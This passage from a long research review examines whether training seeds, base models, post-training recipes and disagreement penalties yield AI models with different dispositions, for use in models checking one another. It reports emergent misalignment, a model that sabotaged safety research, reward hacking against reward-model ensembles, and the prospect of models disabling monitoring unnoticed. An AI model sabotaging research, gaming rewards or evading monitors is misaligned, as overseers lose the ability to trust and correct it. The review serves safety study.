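In the first three rows, the data determined the direction and the seed affected only the size, but in the last row the seed also determined the direction. Perhaps short answers encourage a model to commit while caveats encourage it to hold back, and small random differences in training settled which had more effect. Han couldn't identify which features of the answers were responsible. The differences between runs could have come from the order of the examples, which the seed fixed, or from the random starting values of the small set of weights added for fine-tuning, which also varied.

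Experiments with few seeds can miss effects of this size. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* found more variation between seeds than between any of the data or recipe changes it tested. It estimated that detecting its largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds per setting, and that detecting an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40.

Small details of the data can matter as much as chance. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 14 billion weights on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Forty examples of safe advice seemed to remove the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice didn't bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, the risky advice made the model misaligned again. For this reason they call emergent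 misalignment brittle, though they did reproduce it. Their result concerns the data, not the seed, but two recipes a developer considers equivalent could likewise differ in whether they produce a misaligned model, for reasons unrelated to the content of the examples.

All of these experiments varied the fine-tuning but started from one pretrained copy of each model, so they may leave out the larger source of variation. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) combined seven pretraining seeds with 14 fine-tuning seeds each and measured how well the fine-tuning generalized. The pretraining seed accounted for 89.9% of the variance. In a second experiment, with 43 randomly chosen pretraining seeds and 10 fine-tuning seeds each, it accounted for 73.6%. Neither the initialization nor the data order alone predicted the result, much as neither alone preserved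 a model's refusal profile. The paper didn't measure misalignment, but if misalignment follows the same pattern, models fine-tuned from one base model with different seeds would vary much less than models from complete reruns of the recipe.

Zhang and colleagues found a related sign that the starting model matters. They used a model's internal activity on each prompt before the harmful fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards, and this explained 20–50% of the variation between prompts.

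### Whether the seed changes the kind of misalignment

Runs with the same misalignment score can be misaligned in different ways. Evans points out that a model could be misaligned by admiring the Nazis, or by wanting to make as many paperclips as possible and not caring about people. Domingues and colleagues therefore measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and hostility to humans, in eight models fine-tuned on 13 datasets. Models with similar overall rates could differ greatly in which behaviours they showed. They also cite earlier work in which insecure code tended to produce models that sought control and violated privacy, while bad advice tended to produce models that made directly harmful recommendations. This is evidence that the data affects which kind of misalignment appears. Domingues and colleagues used only one seed for each combination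 of model and dataset, so their results can't show how much the seed affects it.

The experiments by Schreiber and Goldstein allow a crude comparison between seeds, because they also tested whether insecure code made models less truthful on questions that invite common misconceptions. Applying their cut-off to both tests gives:

| Model | Seed 100 | Seed 200 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Misaligned and less truthful | Misaligned and less truthful |
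| Qwen3-235B | Misaligned only | Misaligned and less truthful |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Less truthful only | Misaligned and less truthful |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | Less truthful only | Misaligned and less truthful |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | Neither | Misaligned only |

The seed changed the combination in four of the five models, although some of these changes may again be results that fell just on either side of a cut-off. In two models, the seed also affected the order in which the changes appeared. With seed 200, Llama-3.1-70B became significantly less truthful only after learning 93% of the coding task, but with seed 100 it did so before making any measurable progress on the task. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base did the reverse, becoming less truthful early with seed 200 and only after learning the whole task with seed 100.

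Han's results suggest that the seed has a narrower effect. In the Korean model, nearly all the change in stereotyped answers came from how often the model answered. Changes in the share of its answers that followed a stereotype contributed less than half a point in every trained version, including the one where the direction of the change depended on the seed. This is only weak evidence that the model's preferences stayed the same, because each version answered a different set of questions.

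Most of these tests score short pieces of text, which are poor evidence of a goal. A model can complete a sentence with a threat without being disposed to carry out threats. Evans gives a better example. Anthropic trained a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks, then used it in a real codebase for safety research, where it tried to sabotage the research. This is closer to competently pursuing a bad goal. Repeating the experiment with many seeds would show whether every run produces a model that attempts sabotage, and whether the models that do have the same goal.

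Current evidence is fairly good that the seed changes how strongly misalignment appears, and in borderline cases the seed may decide whether a test detects it. There is little evidence that the seed changes which bad disposition a model acquires, mainly because no one has compared detailed profiles over many seeds. The training data has a clearer effect on the kind of misalignment, so a developer who wants models with different dispositions from one base model has more reason to change the examples or the post-training method than the seed.

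## One base model given several kinds of post-training

A developer who wants several models with different dispositions can pretrain one base model and post-train it several times, changing the examples, the training method, the behaviour that earns reward, or the written principles graders use to rate answers. The resulting models belong to one lineage, but their recipes differ after pretraining.

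Reusing one base model can save an even larger share of the computing than it did in the refusal experiment, where the pretraining runs were short and post-training took about a twenty-fifth as much computing as pretraining. OLMo-2-1B, an open model with one billion weights, was pretrained on about four trillion tokens. *Similar Models Learn Differently* post-trained versions of it on 100,000 example answers and 60,000 pairs of better and worse answers. If every text were 1,000 tokens long, that would be 220 million tokens, or one for every 18,000 used in pretraining. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* rejected the idea of pretraining one model on several bodies of text to see how they affected its biases, calling it "costly and unrealistic". The saving is smaller for a developer who relies heavily on reinforcement learning, because the model then has to write many answers to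 each prompt.

### Three kinds of post-training

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer shows the model prompts with good answers and adjusts its weights to make those answers more probable.

A common version of preference optimization, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the better answer in each pair relative to the worse one, and measures both against a frozen copy of the model from the start of the stage. It minimizes

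−log σ( β [ log π(a)/π₀(a) − log π(b)/π₀(b) ] )

where a is the better answer, b the worse one, π the model, π₀ the frozen copy, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The setting β controls how far the model can move from the copy.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning that has the model answer each prompt several times and compares each answer's reward with the others:

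advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and the rest less probable. If four answers out of eight earn a reward of 1 and four earn 0, their advantages are +1 and −1. If all eight answers are the same, they all earn the average reward, and that prompt doesn't change the model. GRPO therefore has little effect on a model that gives nearly the same answer every time it sees a prompt.

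### Opinions by five routes

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, used opinion surveys from the Pew Research Center to give models particular values. They chose pairs of groups that differed in party, education or religion, and kept the questions on which the two groups' most common answers differed. This left 200 questions for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion. They reworded some of the questions in 25 ways each for training and held back the rest, so they could test the models on both trained and unseen questions.

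They then made 11 versions of the training data, in which the share of answers from the first group rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. They post-trained three base models of seven or eight billion weights (Llama, Qwen and OLMo) by five paths. Every path began with supervised fine-tuning. Four of them continued with DPO, GRPO or both, and in those only the last stage used the uneven mixture. Liu and colleagues scored each model by

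agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions on which it gave the first and the second group's most common answer. For example, a Llama model that learned from 60% Democratic answers by supervised fine-tuning alone scored 0.72, which exaggerates the imbalance in its data by 12 points. The table averages this exaggeration over the three base models and three pairs of groups. A negative number means the model's preference was weaker than the imbalance in its data.

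| Post-training path | Questions the training covered (points) | Questions it didn't cover (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | +15.4 | −5.0 |
| Then DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 |
| Then GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 |
| Then DPO, then GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 |
| Then GRPO, then DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 |

Training with DPO before GRPO produced the least exaggeration. Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO had made the models so confident that their answers gave GRPO little variety to work with. Having the models reason before answering also reduced the exaggeration.

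The data had a much larger effect than the path. After supervised fine-tuning, Llama's agreement with Democrats rose from 0.00 with wholly Republican data to 0.99 with wholly Democratic data. Llama needed 80% Democratic answers to reach a score of about 0.75 on the path with DPO before GRPO, and 60% on the other paths.

The seed had the smallest effect. Liu and colleagues ran all five paths on the party questions with three seeds, which changed the order of the examples, the starting values of the small set of weights added for fine-tuning, and the answers the models wrote during GRPO. The typical standard deviation between seeds ranged from 0.012 to 0.076, depending on the base model and the path. When GRPO followed supervised fine-tuning, it was 0.064 for Qwen and OLMo. When DPO followed instead, it was at most 0.023 for all three base models. This supports the argument that reinforcement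 learning adds path dependence of its own, although Llama's figures for the two methods were almost equal. Differences this small could change which group a model favours only if its data is nearly balanced.

The models' opinions may be shallower than these scores suggest. When the researchers reversed the order of the answers to each question, the effect of the training data usually reversed too. The models had learned to answer with an option's number, and the options often ran from one end of a scale to the other, so they seem to have learned partly to choose high or low numbers. Choosing high numbers would be a proxy for agreeing with a group, just as the right-hand end of a CoinRun level was a proxy for the coin, and a model could agree with Democrats 97% of the time this way without having a political goal.

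### The same answers after different histories

When a developer post-trains a model in several stages, the early stages can still affect the final model. Liu and colleagues gave 11 copies of Llama different party preferences by supervised fine-tuning, then trained each copy further on every data mixture. A second round of supervised fine-tuning overrode the first, and every copy reached an even balance with a final mixture between 40% and 60%. DPO on balanced data left the copies close to their initial preferences. When the further training was DPO and then GRPO, 4 of the 11 Llama copies and 8 of the 11 OLMo copies never reached an even balance with any final mixture.

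Two models can also give similar answers but differ in how easily those answers change. The researchers took Llama models that favoured Democrats after two stages of training and measured how often various interventions switched an answer to the Republican one:

| Preference after the first stage | A prompt tells the model to pick the other answer | Researchers partly undo the last stage's changes to the weights |
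|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 39% | 13% |
| Republican | 2% | 59% |
| Democratic | 14% | 1% |

These models would give similar answers to a survey, but instructions sway one kind and changes to the weights sway another. A developer who compares variants of one base model only by what they say could miss such differences, as well as similarities.

### A short final stretch of pretraining

The two copies of a small model that refused similarly and then lost different amounts of refusal came from a larger experiment in *Similar Models Learn Differently*. The researchers took OLMo-2-1B after 49 billion tokens of pretraining, made six branches, and trained each on another 500 million tokens of one kind of text: ordinary web pages, filtered web pages, writing about how AI should behave, safety text, mathematics or synthetic educational text. The safety text consisted of harmful requests, unsafe draft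 answers and critiques of those drafts. All six then had the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO, with three seeds.

The web and safety branches were the two copies that refused similarly. DPO reduced refusals of harmful requests by an average of 32.2 percentage points in the web branch and 24.0 in the safety branch. This 8.2-point gap had a standard deviation of 0.9 across seeds, so the content of the final stretch mattered much more than the post-training seed.

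The researchers also gave two branches the same safety text and filtered web text in opposite orders. The table shows the refusals each branch lost, in percentage points, on three sets of harmful requests:

| Final text before post-training | AdvBench | BeaverTails | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 11.7 | 33.0 | 51.9 |
| Safety text | 8.4 | 27.8 | 35.7 |
| Safety text, then filtered web text | 12.7 | 44.2 | 50.7 |
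| Filtered web text, then safety text | 2.6 | 25.2 | 34.8 |

The safety text protected refusals only when it came last. This is a form of path dependence, but later text erases the effect of earlier text.

The gap didn't depend on DPO. When the researchers used GRPO to teach the web and safety branches to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, both reached about 59% accuracy. During this training, refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web branch and 6.1 points in the safety branch, although neither the task nor its reward involved safety.

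The text about how AI should behave, including OpenAI's published specification for its models, had no consistent effect. This is weak evidence about whether a developer can produce different models by changing written principles, because the branch was trained on such text only during pretraining, and nobody graded its answers against it.

These results suggest a middle course, in which a developer repeats only the end of pretraining before varying the post-training. But the protection faded as the final stretch became a smaller part of the whole, from 9.1 points when the branches split after 49 billion tokens to 3.0 after 504 billion and 0.5 after four trillion. (These figures include some test prompts that overlapped with the safety text.) The final stretch would have to be about 40 billion tokens long to make up 1% of a four-trillion-token run, and the researchers didn't test one of that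 length. The safety branch also refused more harmless requests than the web branch, so it had kept a general tendency to refuse rather than a better understanding of harm.

### Biases that follow the base model

Cognitive biases are systematic errors of judgement, such as letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, found stronger biases in post-trained models, which suggested that post-training might be the cause. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* tested this with OLMo-7B and T5-11B, which normally use different sets of instruction data (example requests with good answers). The researchers fine-tuned each model on its own set and, separately, on the other's, with three seeds for each combination, and measured 32 biases.

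They scored a bias as the difference between the model's answers to two versions of a question, on a scale from −1 to 1. For example, one version only asks the model how much of a budget to allocate, while the other first asks whether it intends to allocate more than 74%.

They then grouped the fine-tuned models by base model and by instruction data, and checked which grouping put similar models together. The silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1, is higher when each model is closer to its own group than to the other group. It was 0.104 for the base model, 0.028 for the instruction data and 0.014 for random groups. The base model therefore mattered more, but its score was still low. On average, models with different base models were only about 12% farther apart than models that shared one. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B that others had fine-tuned on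 two collections of conversations.

Fine-tuning brought out two biases in OLMo and T5, but the base model largely determined their direction. On a test of whether a conclusion's believability affects judgements of an argument's logic, OLMo scored −0.32 after its usual fine-tuning, while T5 scored +0.50. On a test of whether the model overvalues guaranteed outcomes, OLMo scored −0.13 and T5 +0.17. Before fine-tuning, all four scores were between −0.03 and 0.09. When the researchers swapped the instruction data, the scores of most OLMo models stayed negative and those of most T5 models stayed positive.

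Individual bias scores varied moderately between fine-tuning seeds, slightly more than scores on a test of knowledge. Some seeds produced almost none of a bias that was clear with other seeds. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, size and pretraining data, so the experiment can't show whether a second pretraining run of the same recipe would produce different biases.

### Traits that pass between related models

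Two models from one base may also be sensitive to each other's output. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives an example in which researchers prompt a teacher model to be obsessed with cats, have it continue sequences of numbers, and fine-tune a student model on those numbers. The student sometimes becomes fond of cats, although the numbers never mention them. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in a small Qwen model, but not between models that started from different initial weights.

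A little algebra shows why a shared starting point could matter. Suppose both models start from weights θ, and the teacher's trait comes from a small change Δ to those weights. On any set of prompts, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. If the student trains to reduce the squared difference, its first step is ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

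Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. With a different starting point, the student's outputs respond differently to its weights, and the argument no longer applies.

Several experiments support the claim that the effect needs a shared base. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), a Qwen student that learned from an OLMo teacher's numbers named cats as its favourite 1.2% of the time, down from 2.0% before training. Dogs and tigers didn't transfer either, and none of the three transferred clearly in the other direction. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found that even an ability could pass between copies of one base model. A teacher that was good at counting letters answered unrelated requests, and a student from the same base, trained on those answers, improved at the same task by 16.8 percentage points, or by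 32.5 points in a stronger version of the experiment. A student from a different base model scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for a comparison model that learned from an ordinary teacher.

But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* shows that a shared base isn't strictly necessary. It used small base models, and counted a student as a success if it favoured the teacher's animal more than every comparison student did. The increases are in the probability the student gave to that animal, in percentage points:

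| What teacher and student share | Pythia models: successes | Pythia models: median increase | OLMo models: successes | OLMo models: median increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same base model | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| Only the initial weights | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Only the data order (Pythia) or the data (OLMo) | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

The medians cover only the successful students. Even the weakest row had many more successes than chance would produce, but the preference passed much more strongly between copies of one base. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models also tended to need so much training that the students became worse at predicting text.

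Sharing a base model with the teacher gave the student no consistent advantage when it learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token rather than from the teacher's text. Liu and colleagues also found weak transfer to other base models. They had pairs of Llama teachers with opposite opinions answer questions about common sense, general knowledge and mathematics, then trained smaller models on the answers. The teachers in each pair differed by 62.8 points of agreement on average, and their students by 1.5 to 5.6 points.

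A developer with several models from one base has reason to avoid training one on another's output, because a filter that removes every mention of a trait may not stop the trait from passing between them. If it passes, the models would become more alike than their separate recipes suggest. Subliminal learning isn't evidence that the models start with the same goals, because the researchers in these experiments had to give the teacher its trait first.

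### Where the examples run out

The survey experiment showed that changing the post-training data can move two models' stated opinions almost as far apart as the scale allows. Yet copies of one base model with the same post-training refuse almost identically, with a correlation of 0.984, and cognitive biases mostly survive a change of instruction data. These findings are consistent if post-training determines behaviour in situations similar to its examples and the base model has more influence elsewhere. Liu and colleagues trained on reworded versions of the questions they asked, whereas the instruction data in the bias study wasn't about biases. The refusal experiment also supports this explanation, since new safety examples mainly changed responses to prompts that resembled the old ones.

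Some post-training does change behavior that its examples don't cover. In the survey experiment, models' opinions also shifted on questions outside the training, though by less, and emergent misalignment spreads well beyond its training examples. So a developer can't assume that two variants of one base model will agree, or that they will differ, in situations their examples don't cover. Wrongly assuming that they will differ is the greater risk for a developer who wants one model to check another. The situations in which a bad goal would do the most harm, such as a chance to disable monitoring unnoticed, are often ones that nobody wrote examples for, and two models with opposite views on taxes might behave identically in them.

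It is unclear whether any developer has used this strategy to get diversity. Many models share a base, but usually because different groups wanted to adapt it for their own purposes. Liu and colleagues treat the differences that post-training creates as a risk rather than a benefit, because models could misrepresent some groups' opinions. To test the strategy as a safeguard, a researcher would have to post-train one base model with several recipes, as Liu and colleagues did, and then observe how the resulting agents act over many steps in situations that none of the recipes covered.

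## Training models to disagree on purpose

In most of the experiments described so far, chance or a change in the data decided whether two models differed. A developer can also train several models to differ by giving them the same data and an objective that penalizes them for agreeing on inputs the data doesn't cover.

### The objective

For M models, f₁ to f_M, the total loss is

L = (1/M) Σₘ L_train(fₘ) + λ Σ_{i<j} A(fᵢ, fⱼ)

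The first term is the average of the models' ordinary training losses. A measures how much two models agree on a set of unlabelled out-of-distribution inputs, and λ sets how strongly agreement is penalized. If λ is zero, minimizing the loss is the same as training the models separately. If λ is positive, each model must still fit the training data, but differing from the others lowers the loss wherever the recipe is underspecified. The out-of-distribution inputs are often cheap to collect because they need no labels.

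Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, call their version D-BAT. For a yes-or-no question, their penalty on each unlabelled input is

A = −log[p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q]

where p and q are the probabilities that the two models give to "yes". The expression in square brackets is the probability that the two models answer differently. If both give "yes" a probability of 0.9, the penalty is 1.71, and if one gives 0.9 and the other 0.1, it is 0.20. Training both models at once proved unstable, so the researchers trained the first model normally and then trained the second with a penalty for agreeing with it.

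### The two-feature example with a penalty

The earlier toy model predicted w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. When x₁ was three times as large as x₂, every run that started near zero ended near w₁ = 0.3 and w₂ = 0.1, and so followed x₁. A new seed wouldn't produce a model that follows x₂, but a disagreement penalty does:

1. Train the first model as before. It predicts 1 for the training input (+3, +1). For the unfamiliar input (+3, −1), it predicts 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.
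2. Collect unlabelled inputs on which the features disagree, which are (+3, −1) and (−3, +1). Nobody has to decide which feature is right.
3. Train a second model, with weights v₁ and v₂, to fit the training data and give the opposite of the first model's prediction on the unlabelled inputs. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the penalty be the squared distance from that opposite prediction. The loss is then (3v₁ + v₂ − 1)² + λ(3v₁ − v₂ + 0.8)².
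4. Find the weights that make both terms zero. They are v₁ = 0.033 and v₂ = 0.9.

The second model also predicts 1 for the training input but −0.8 for (+3, −1), so it follows x₂. However small λ is, only one pair of weights makes the loss zero, so if training runs for long enough, the starting weights no longer affect where it ends.

The result depends on the unlabelled inputs. If they were like the training inputs, with the two features agreeing, the second model's loss would be (s − 1)² + λ(s + 1)², where s is its prediction for (+3, +1). With λ at 0.1, this loss is lowest when s is about 0.82. The penalty would make the model less accurate without making it any more likely to use x₂.

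Pagliardini and colleagues prove a similar result for two features, such as colour and shape. If the first model uses only colour, and the unlabelled inputs are spread evenly over the combinations missing from training, the best second model uses only shape.

### Three versions for classifiers

Pagliardini and colleagues tested D-BAT on handwritten digits whose colour predicted the digit as reliably as their shape did. For example, every 1 was pink and every 5 was orange. Ordinary models learned the colours and did little better than chance on digits with randomized colours.

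Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, call their method DivDis. It trains one network with several output layers, called heads, and penalizes the mutual information between the heads' answers to unlabelled inputs:

I = Σ P(a, b) log₂ [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

where P(a, b) is the probability that one head answers a and the other b. This guards against a head that simply reverses another's answers, which would disagree with it everywhere while using the same features. If the unlabelled inputs in the toy example contain all four combinations of the two features equally often, a head that follows x₁ and a head that follows x₂ have a mutual information of 0. A head and its reversal have 1 bit, the same as two identical heads.

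Lee and colleagues trained DivDis on photographs in which waterbirds always appeared over water and landbirds over land, then measured accuracy on the worst-scoring combination of bird and background. They chose between the two heads using labels for the 16 photographs on which the heads disagreed most. Two ordinary models put through the same selection step reached only 36.0% on this measure, so the gain came from the penalty.

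Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, penalize models for responding in similar ways to small changes in the input, and use unlabelled data only to learn what natural inputs look like. They made collages of four pictures, any one of which was enough to determine the label, then tested models on collages where only one picture was still informative. Ordinary models had learned to use only the handwritten digit, the easiest of the four. Their method found models that used each of the other three pictures.

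| Method | Test | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-BAT | Digits in random colours | 12.3% | 90.2% |
| DivDis | Birds on the worst background | 34.8% | 82.4% |
| Teney and colleagues | Collages, average over the four pictures | 62.5% | 84.8% |

These figures are for the best model found, and Teney and colleagues assume that the developer can identify it for each test. Doing so may take few labels, but the penalty itself does not show which model is right.

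Another experiment by Teney and colleagues compares the penalty with changing the seed. They took a network that identifies tumours in tissue images, froze everything except the final classifier, and retrained that classifier on the same data. Changing the seed made essentially no difference to its accuracy on images from new hospitals. Adding the penalty produced some classifiers that were better than the ordinary one and some that were worse. The best scored 82.5% after further refinement, compared with 68.4% for ordinary training.

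A developer using one model to check another may not need to know which is right, because their disagreement can be reason enough to ask a person. But two ordinary models that share a shortcut won't disagree when it misleads them both. In a test by Pagliardini and colleagues, sets of four ordinary networks were often more than 90% confident about pictures of objects unlike any in their training. Sets trained to disagree were mostly less than 70% confident, and their accuracy on familiar pictures was only slightly lower, at 91.2% compared with 92%.

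### Agents and language models

*CoinRun* describes a method called ACE that looks for several explanations of the reward, and tests it on an agent. The agent first trained on the usual levels, then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without receiving any reward. ACE used both sets of levels to produce two hypotheses about what earned reward: reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin.

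The researchers propose showing a person one picture that illustrates each hypothesis and asking which is right. After the coin was selected, the agent trained for another 100,000 steps on its own estimate of that reward. It then got the coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with 59.13% for the ordinary agent and 65.42% for an agent that pursued the average of both hypotheses. This is more direct evidence about goals than the classifier results, because the hypotheses are explicit candidates for what the agent should pursue. But the evidence covers one game, and ACE is proprietary, so outsiders can't easily check how it would do elsewhere.

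Rewarding disagreement has been less successful in language models. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) trained groups of models to differ in their internal activity or their predictions, then combined them to predict unfamiliar text. No version beat a group of models that differed only at random, although training for different internal activity had clearly helped with images. Yunis measured how well the combined models predicted text, so the individual models might still have learned different things.

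*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) helps explain the lack of improvement. It split a branch off a language model partway through training and rewarded the branch for predicting differently from its parent. With one way of averaging two models' predictions,

loss of the pair = average loss of the two models − spread

where the spread measures how much their predictions differ. The reward increased the spread by 2.30 to 2.72 times, but the models' own predictions got worse, which cancelled 93–106% of the added spread. The reward applied to text from the branch's training data. As in the toy example with unsuitable inputs, the branch had to give up accuracy to differ. The result therefore doesn't show that a penalty on unfamiliar text would fail.

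Neither experiment tested whether the models developed different dispositions. A suitable test would give several copies of a base model the same safety training, penalize them for agreeing with each other on unfamiliar dilemmas, and then observe how they behave as agents.

### Reward models with different seeds

Developers have more experience combining reward models, which score a language model's outputs during post-training. A reward model learns from pairs of answers that people have compared. It predicts that people will prefer answer b to answer a with probability σ(r(b) − r(a)), where r is the score it gives an answer and σ is the logistic function. Developers then train the language model to earn high scores, and it may learn to give answers that score well but that people wouldn't endorse, which researchers call reward hacking. If different reward models make different mistakes,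 combining them should make the scores harder to exploit.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this by pretraining T5 language models from five seeds at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model five times per task, giving 25 reward models for each task and size. The pretraining seed determined a model's starting weights and data order, and also which sample of the training text it read.

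The 25 largest reward models for summaries had an average accuracy of 71.4% on held-out comparisons, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 candidate answers, they chose differently more than half the time, on both summaries and helpful dialogue. Reward models from the same pretraining run tended to make the same overestimates. As a language model trained against one reward model, the other models' scores agreed less and less, especially if their pretraining differed.

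The researchers then averaged the scores of five reward models and used the average to choose among candidate summaries. To evaluate the choices, a larger reward model compared them with summaries from the language model before this selection:

| Reward models used to choose | Chosen summary wins |
|---|---|
| One model (average) | 85.3% |
| Five with different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Five with different pretraining seeds | 90% |

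Varying the pretraining seed removed about a third of the losses, compared with about a seventh when only the fine-tuning seed varied. This fits the refusal experiment, where the pretraining run had more influence than the post-training seed. The larger reward model may have shared the smaller ones' errors, since it trained on the same comparisons. A separate language model that hadn't seen those comparisons also favoured the ensembles. But its verdicts showed no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble when they chose among candidates for helpful dialogue.

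### Errors that every reward model shares

An ensemble of reward models from five pretraining runs still didn't prevent reward hacking. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, the language model wrote lists about half the time, and three of the five members produced the same effect on their own. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. When the reward was for factual accuracy, they instead became short and left out numbers, because a summary with few claims is rarely wrong. In that task, both kinds of ensemble were only slightly better than a single reward model.

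Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles detect uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but poorly far from the training data, where all the members may extend a pattern in the same wrong direction. For example, people slightly preferred longer summaries, and all the reward models extended that preference to lengths outside their training data. Reinforcement learning pushes outputs towards such regions because they score highly there. The shared inductive bias then matters more than the seeds, as it did for the CoinRun agents.

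Later studies have mostly confirmed this. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles that need less compute because the members share most of a network or the developer averages their weights, but the members of such ensembles have less room to differ. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested three reward models meant to resist reward hacking, including one that was an average of several models fine-tuned from the same starting model. All three scored biased answers above unbiased ones, and reinforcement learning against each of them increased the bias.

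Using separately developed models isn't enough either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) averaged the judgements of the model being trained with those of three frozen models from other developers. The rewards became smoother, but the trained model still found strategies that fooled the group. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) likewise concludes from earlier work that different seeds or models don't guarantee different errors once training has pushed outputs towards high scores.

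Eisenstein and colleagues varied only the seeds. Penalizing reward models for agreeing on the unusual outputs that reinforcement learning produces might make them disagree where changing the seed doesn't, but people would then have to decide which reward model was right about those outputs.

### What the penalty can't guarantee

A disagreement penalty can separate two goals only on inputs where they lead to different behaviour. In CoinRun, those inputs are levels where the coin is not at the end. When Langosco and colleagues mixed such levels into ordinary training, the agent became less likely to pursue the wrong goal. With the penalty, the developer does not have to specify the reward in these levels, but still has to find them. If two goals lead to different behaviour only when a model could disable its monitoring, the unlabelled inputs would have to include realistic situations where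 it could do so.

The choice of inputs on which models are trained to disagree can make a large difference. In one of the D-BAT experiments, each image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a car or a truck. Accuracy at recognizing the vehicle was 73.3% when the unlabelled images also showed cars and trucks, but 58.0% when they showed other things, such as frogs and cats. Guessing would give 50%. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) proposes a method that doesn't need a separate unlabelled set, but a model's training data may contain no example on which its possible goals differ.

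Models can also satisfy the penalty in trivial ways. When Teney and colleagues left out the part of their method that keeps models sensitive to natural features, each model relied on only one or a few pixels. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that their method fails when a model can more easily tell the unlabelled inputs from the training inputs than learn a different feature. The second model could then follow the first model's rule on the training inputs and reverse its answers on the unlabelled ones. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) reports a similar problem in a single language model rewarded for giving varied answers to mathematics problems. The model wrote correct answers and varied them by adding irrelevant text. When the researchers rewarded variety only in text related to the question, the model added random text that was superficially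 related.

As with refusal profiles, models can disagree substantially in their answers without having different goals. The penalty makes the unlabelled inputs part of the training, so two models that both aim to do whatever training rewards will answer those inputs differently, because differing lowers the loss. They may still act alike everywhere else. Detecting this would require testing the models in situations that neither the training data nor the penalty covered.

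## How different models from separate developers are

A disagreement penalty works only if the developer has inputs on which the possible goals would lead to different behavior. A developer without such inputs might instead use a second model from another company, assuming that its different data, architecture and post-training will produce the differences that a new seed doesn't. Kishino and colleagues found that next-word predictions do differ far more between two randomly chosen language models than between two seeds of one recipe. But the second model can catch errors only if it is right where the first is wrong, so several research groups have compared models' mistakes.

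### How to count shared mistakes

Two accurate models agree on most questions because each question has one right answer. If each is right 90% of the time and they err independently, both are right on 81% of questions. Researchers therefore often look only at the questions both models got wrong and count how often they chose the same wrong answer. On questions with four options, models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time.

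That baseline is too low when one wrong answer is more tempting than the others. If 80% of the models that get a question wrong choose the same option and the rest split evenly between the other two, then two models that independently get it wrong will give the same wrong answer 66% of the time (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.66).

Differences in difficulty between questions also distort the comparison. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and two models each get 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones right. Each has an accuracy of 50%, so a baseline that uses only accuracy predicts that they will be both right or both wrong on half the questions. The expected figure is actually 82%, even if they err independently within each group. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that no baseline is neutral, because researchers can define a question's difficulty only relative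 to a particular set of models and questions.

A developer who wants one model to check another doesn't need to know why both make the same mistake, because the check will miss it either way. The baseline matters for deciding whether the models resemble each other or have only faced the same test.

### Wrong answers across companies

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, counted shared wrong answers on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions:

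| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement if wrong answers were random | Average agreement when both models are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 12.7% | 42.3% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 33.3% | 60% |

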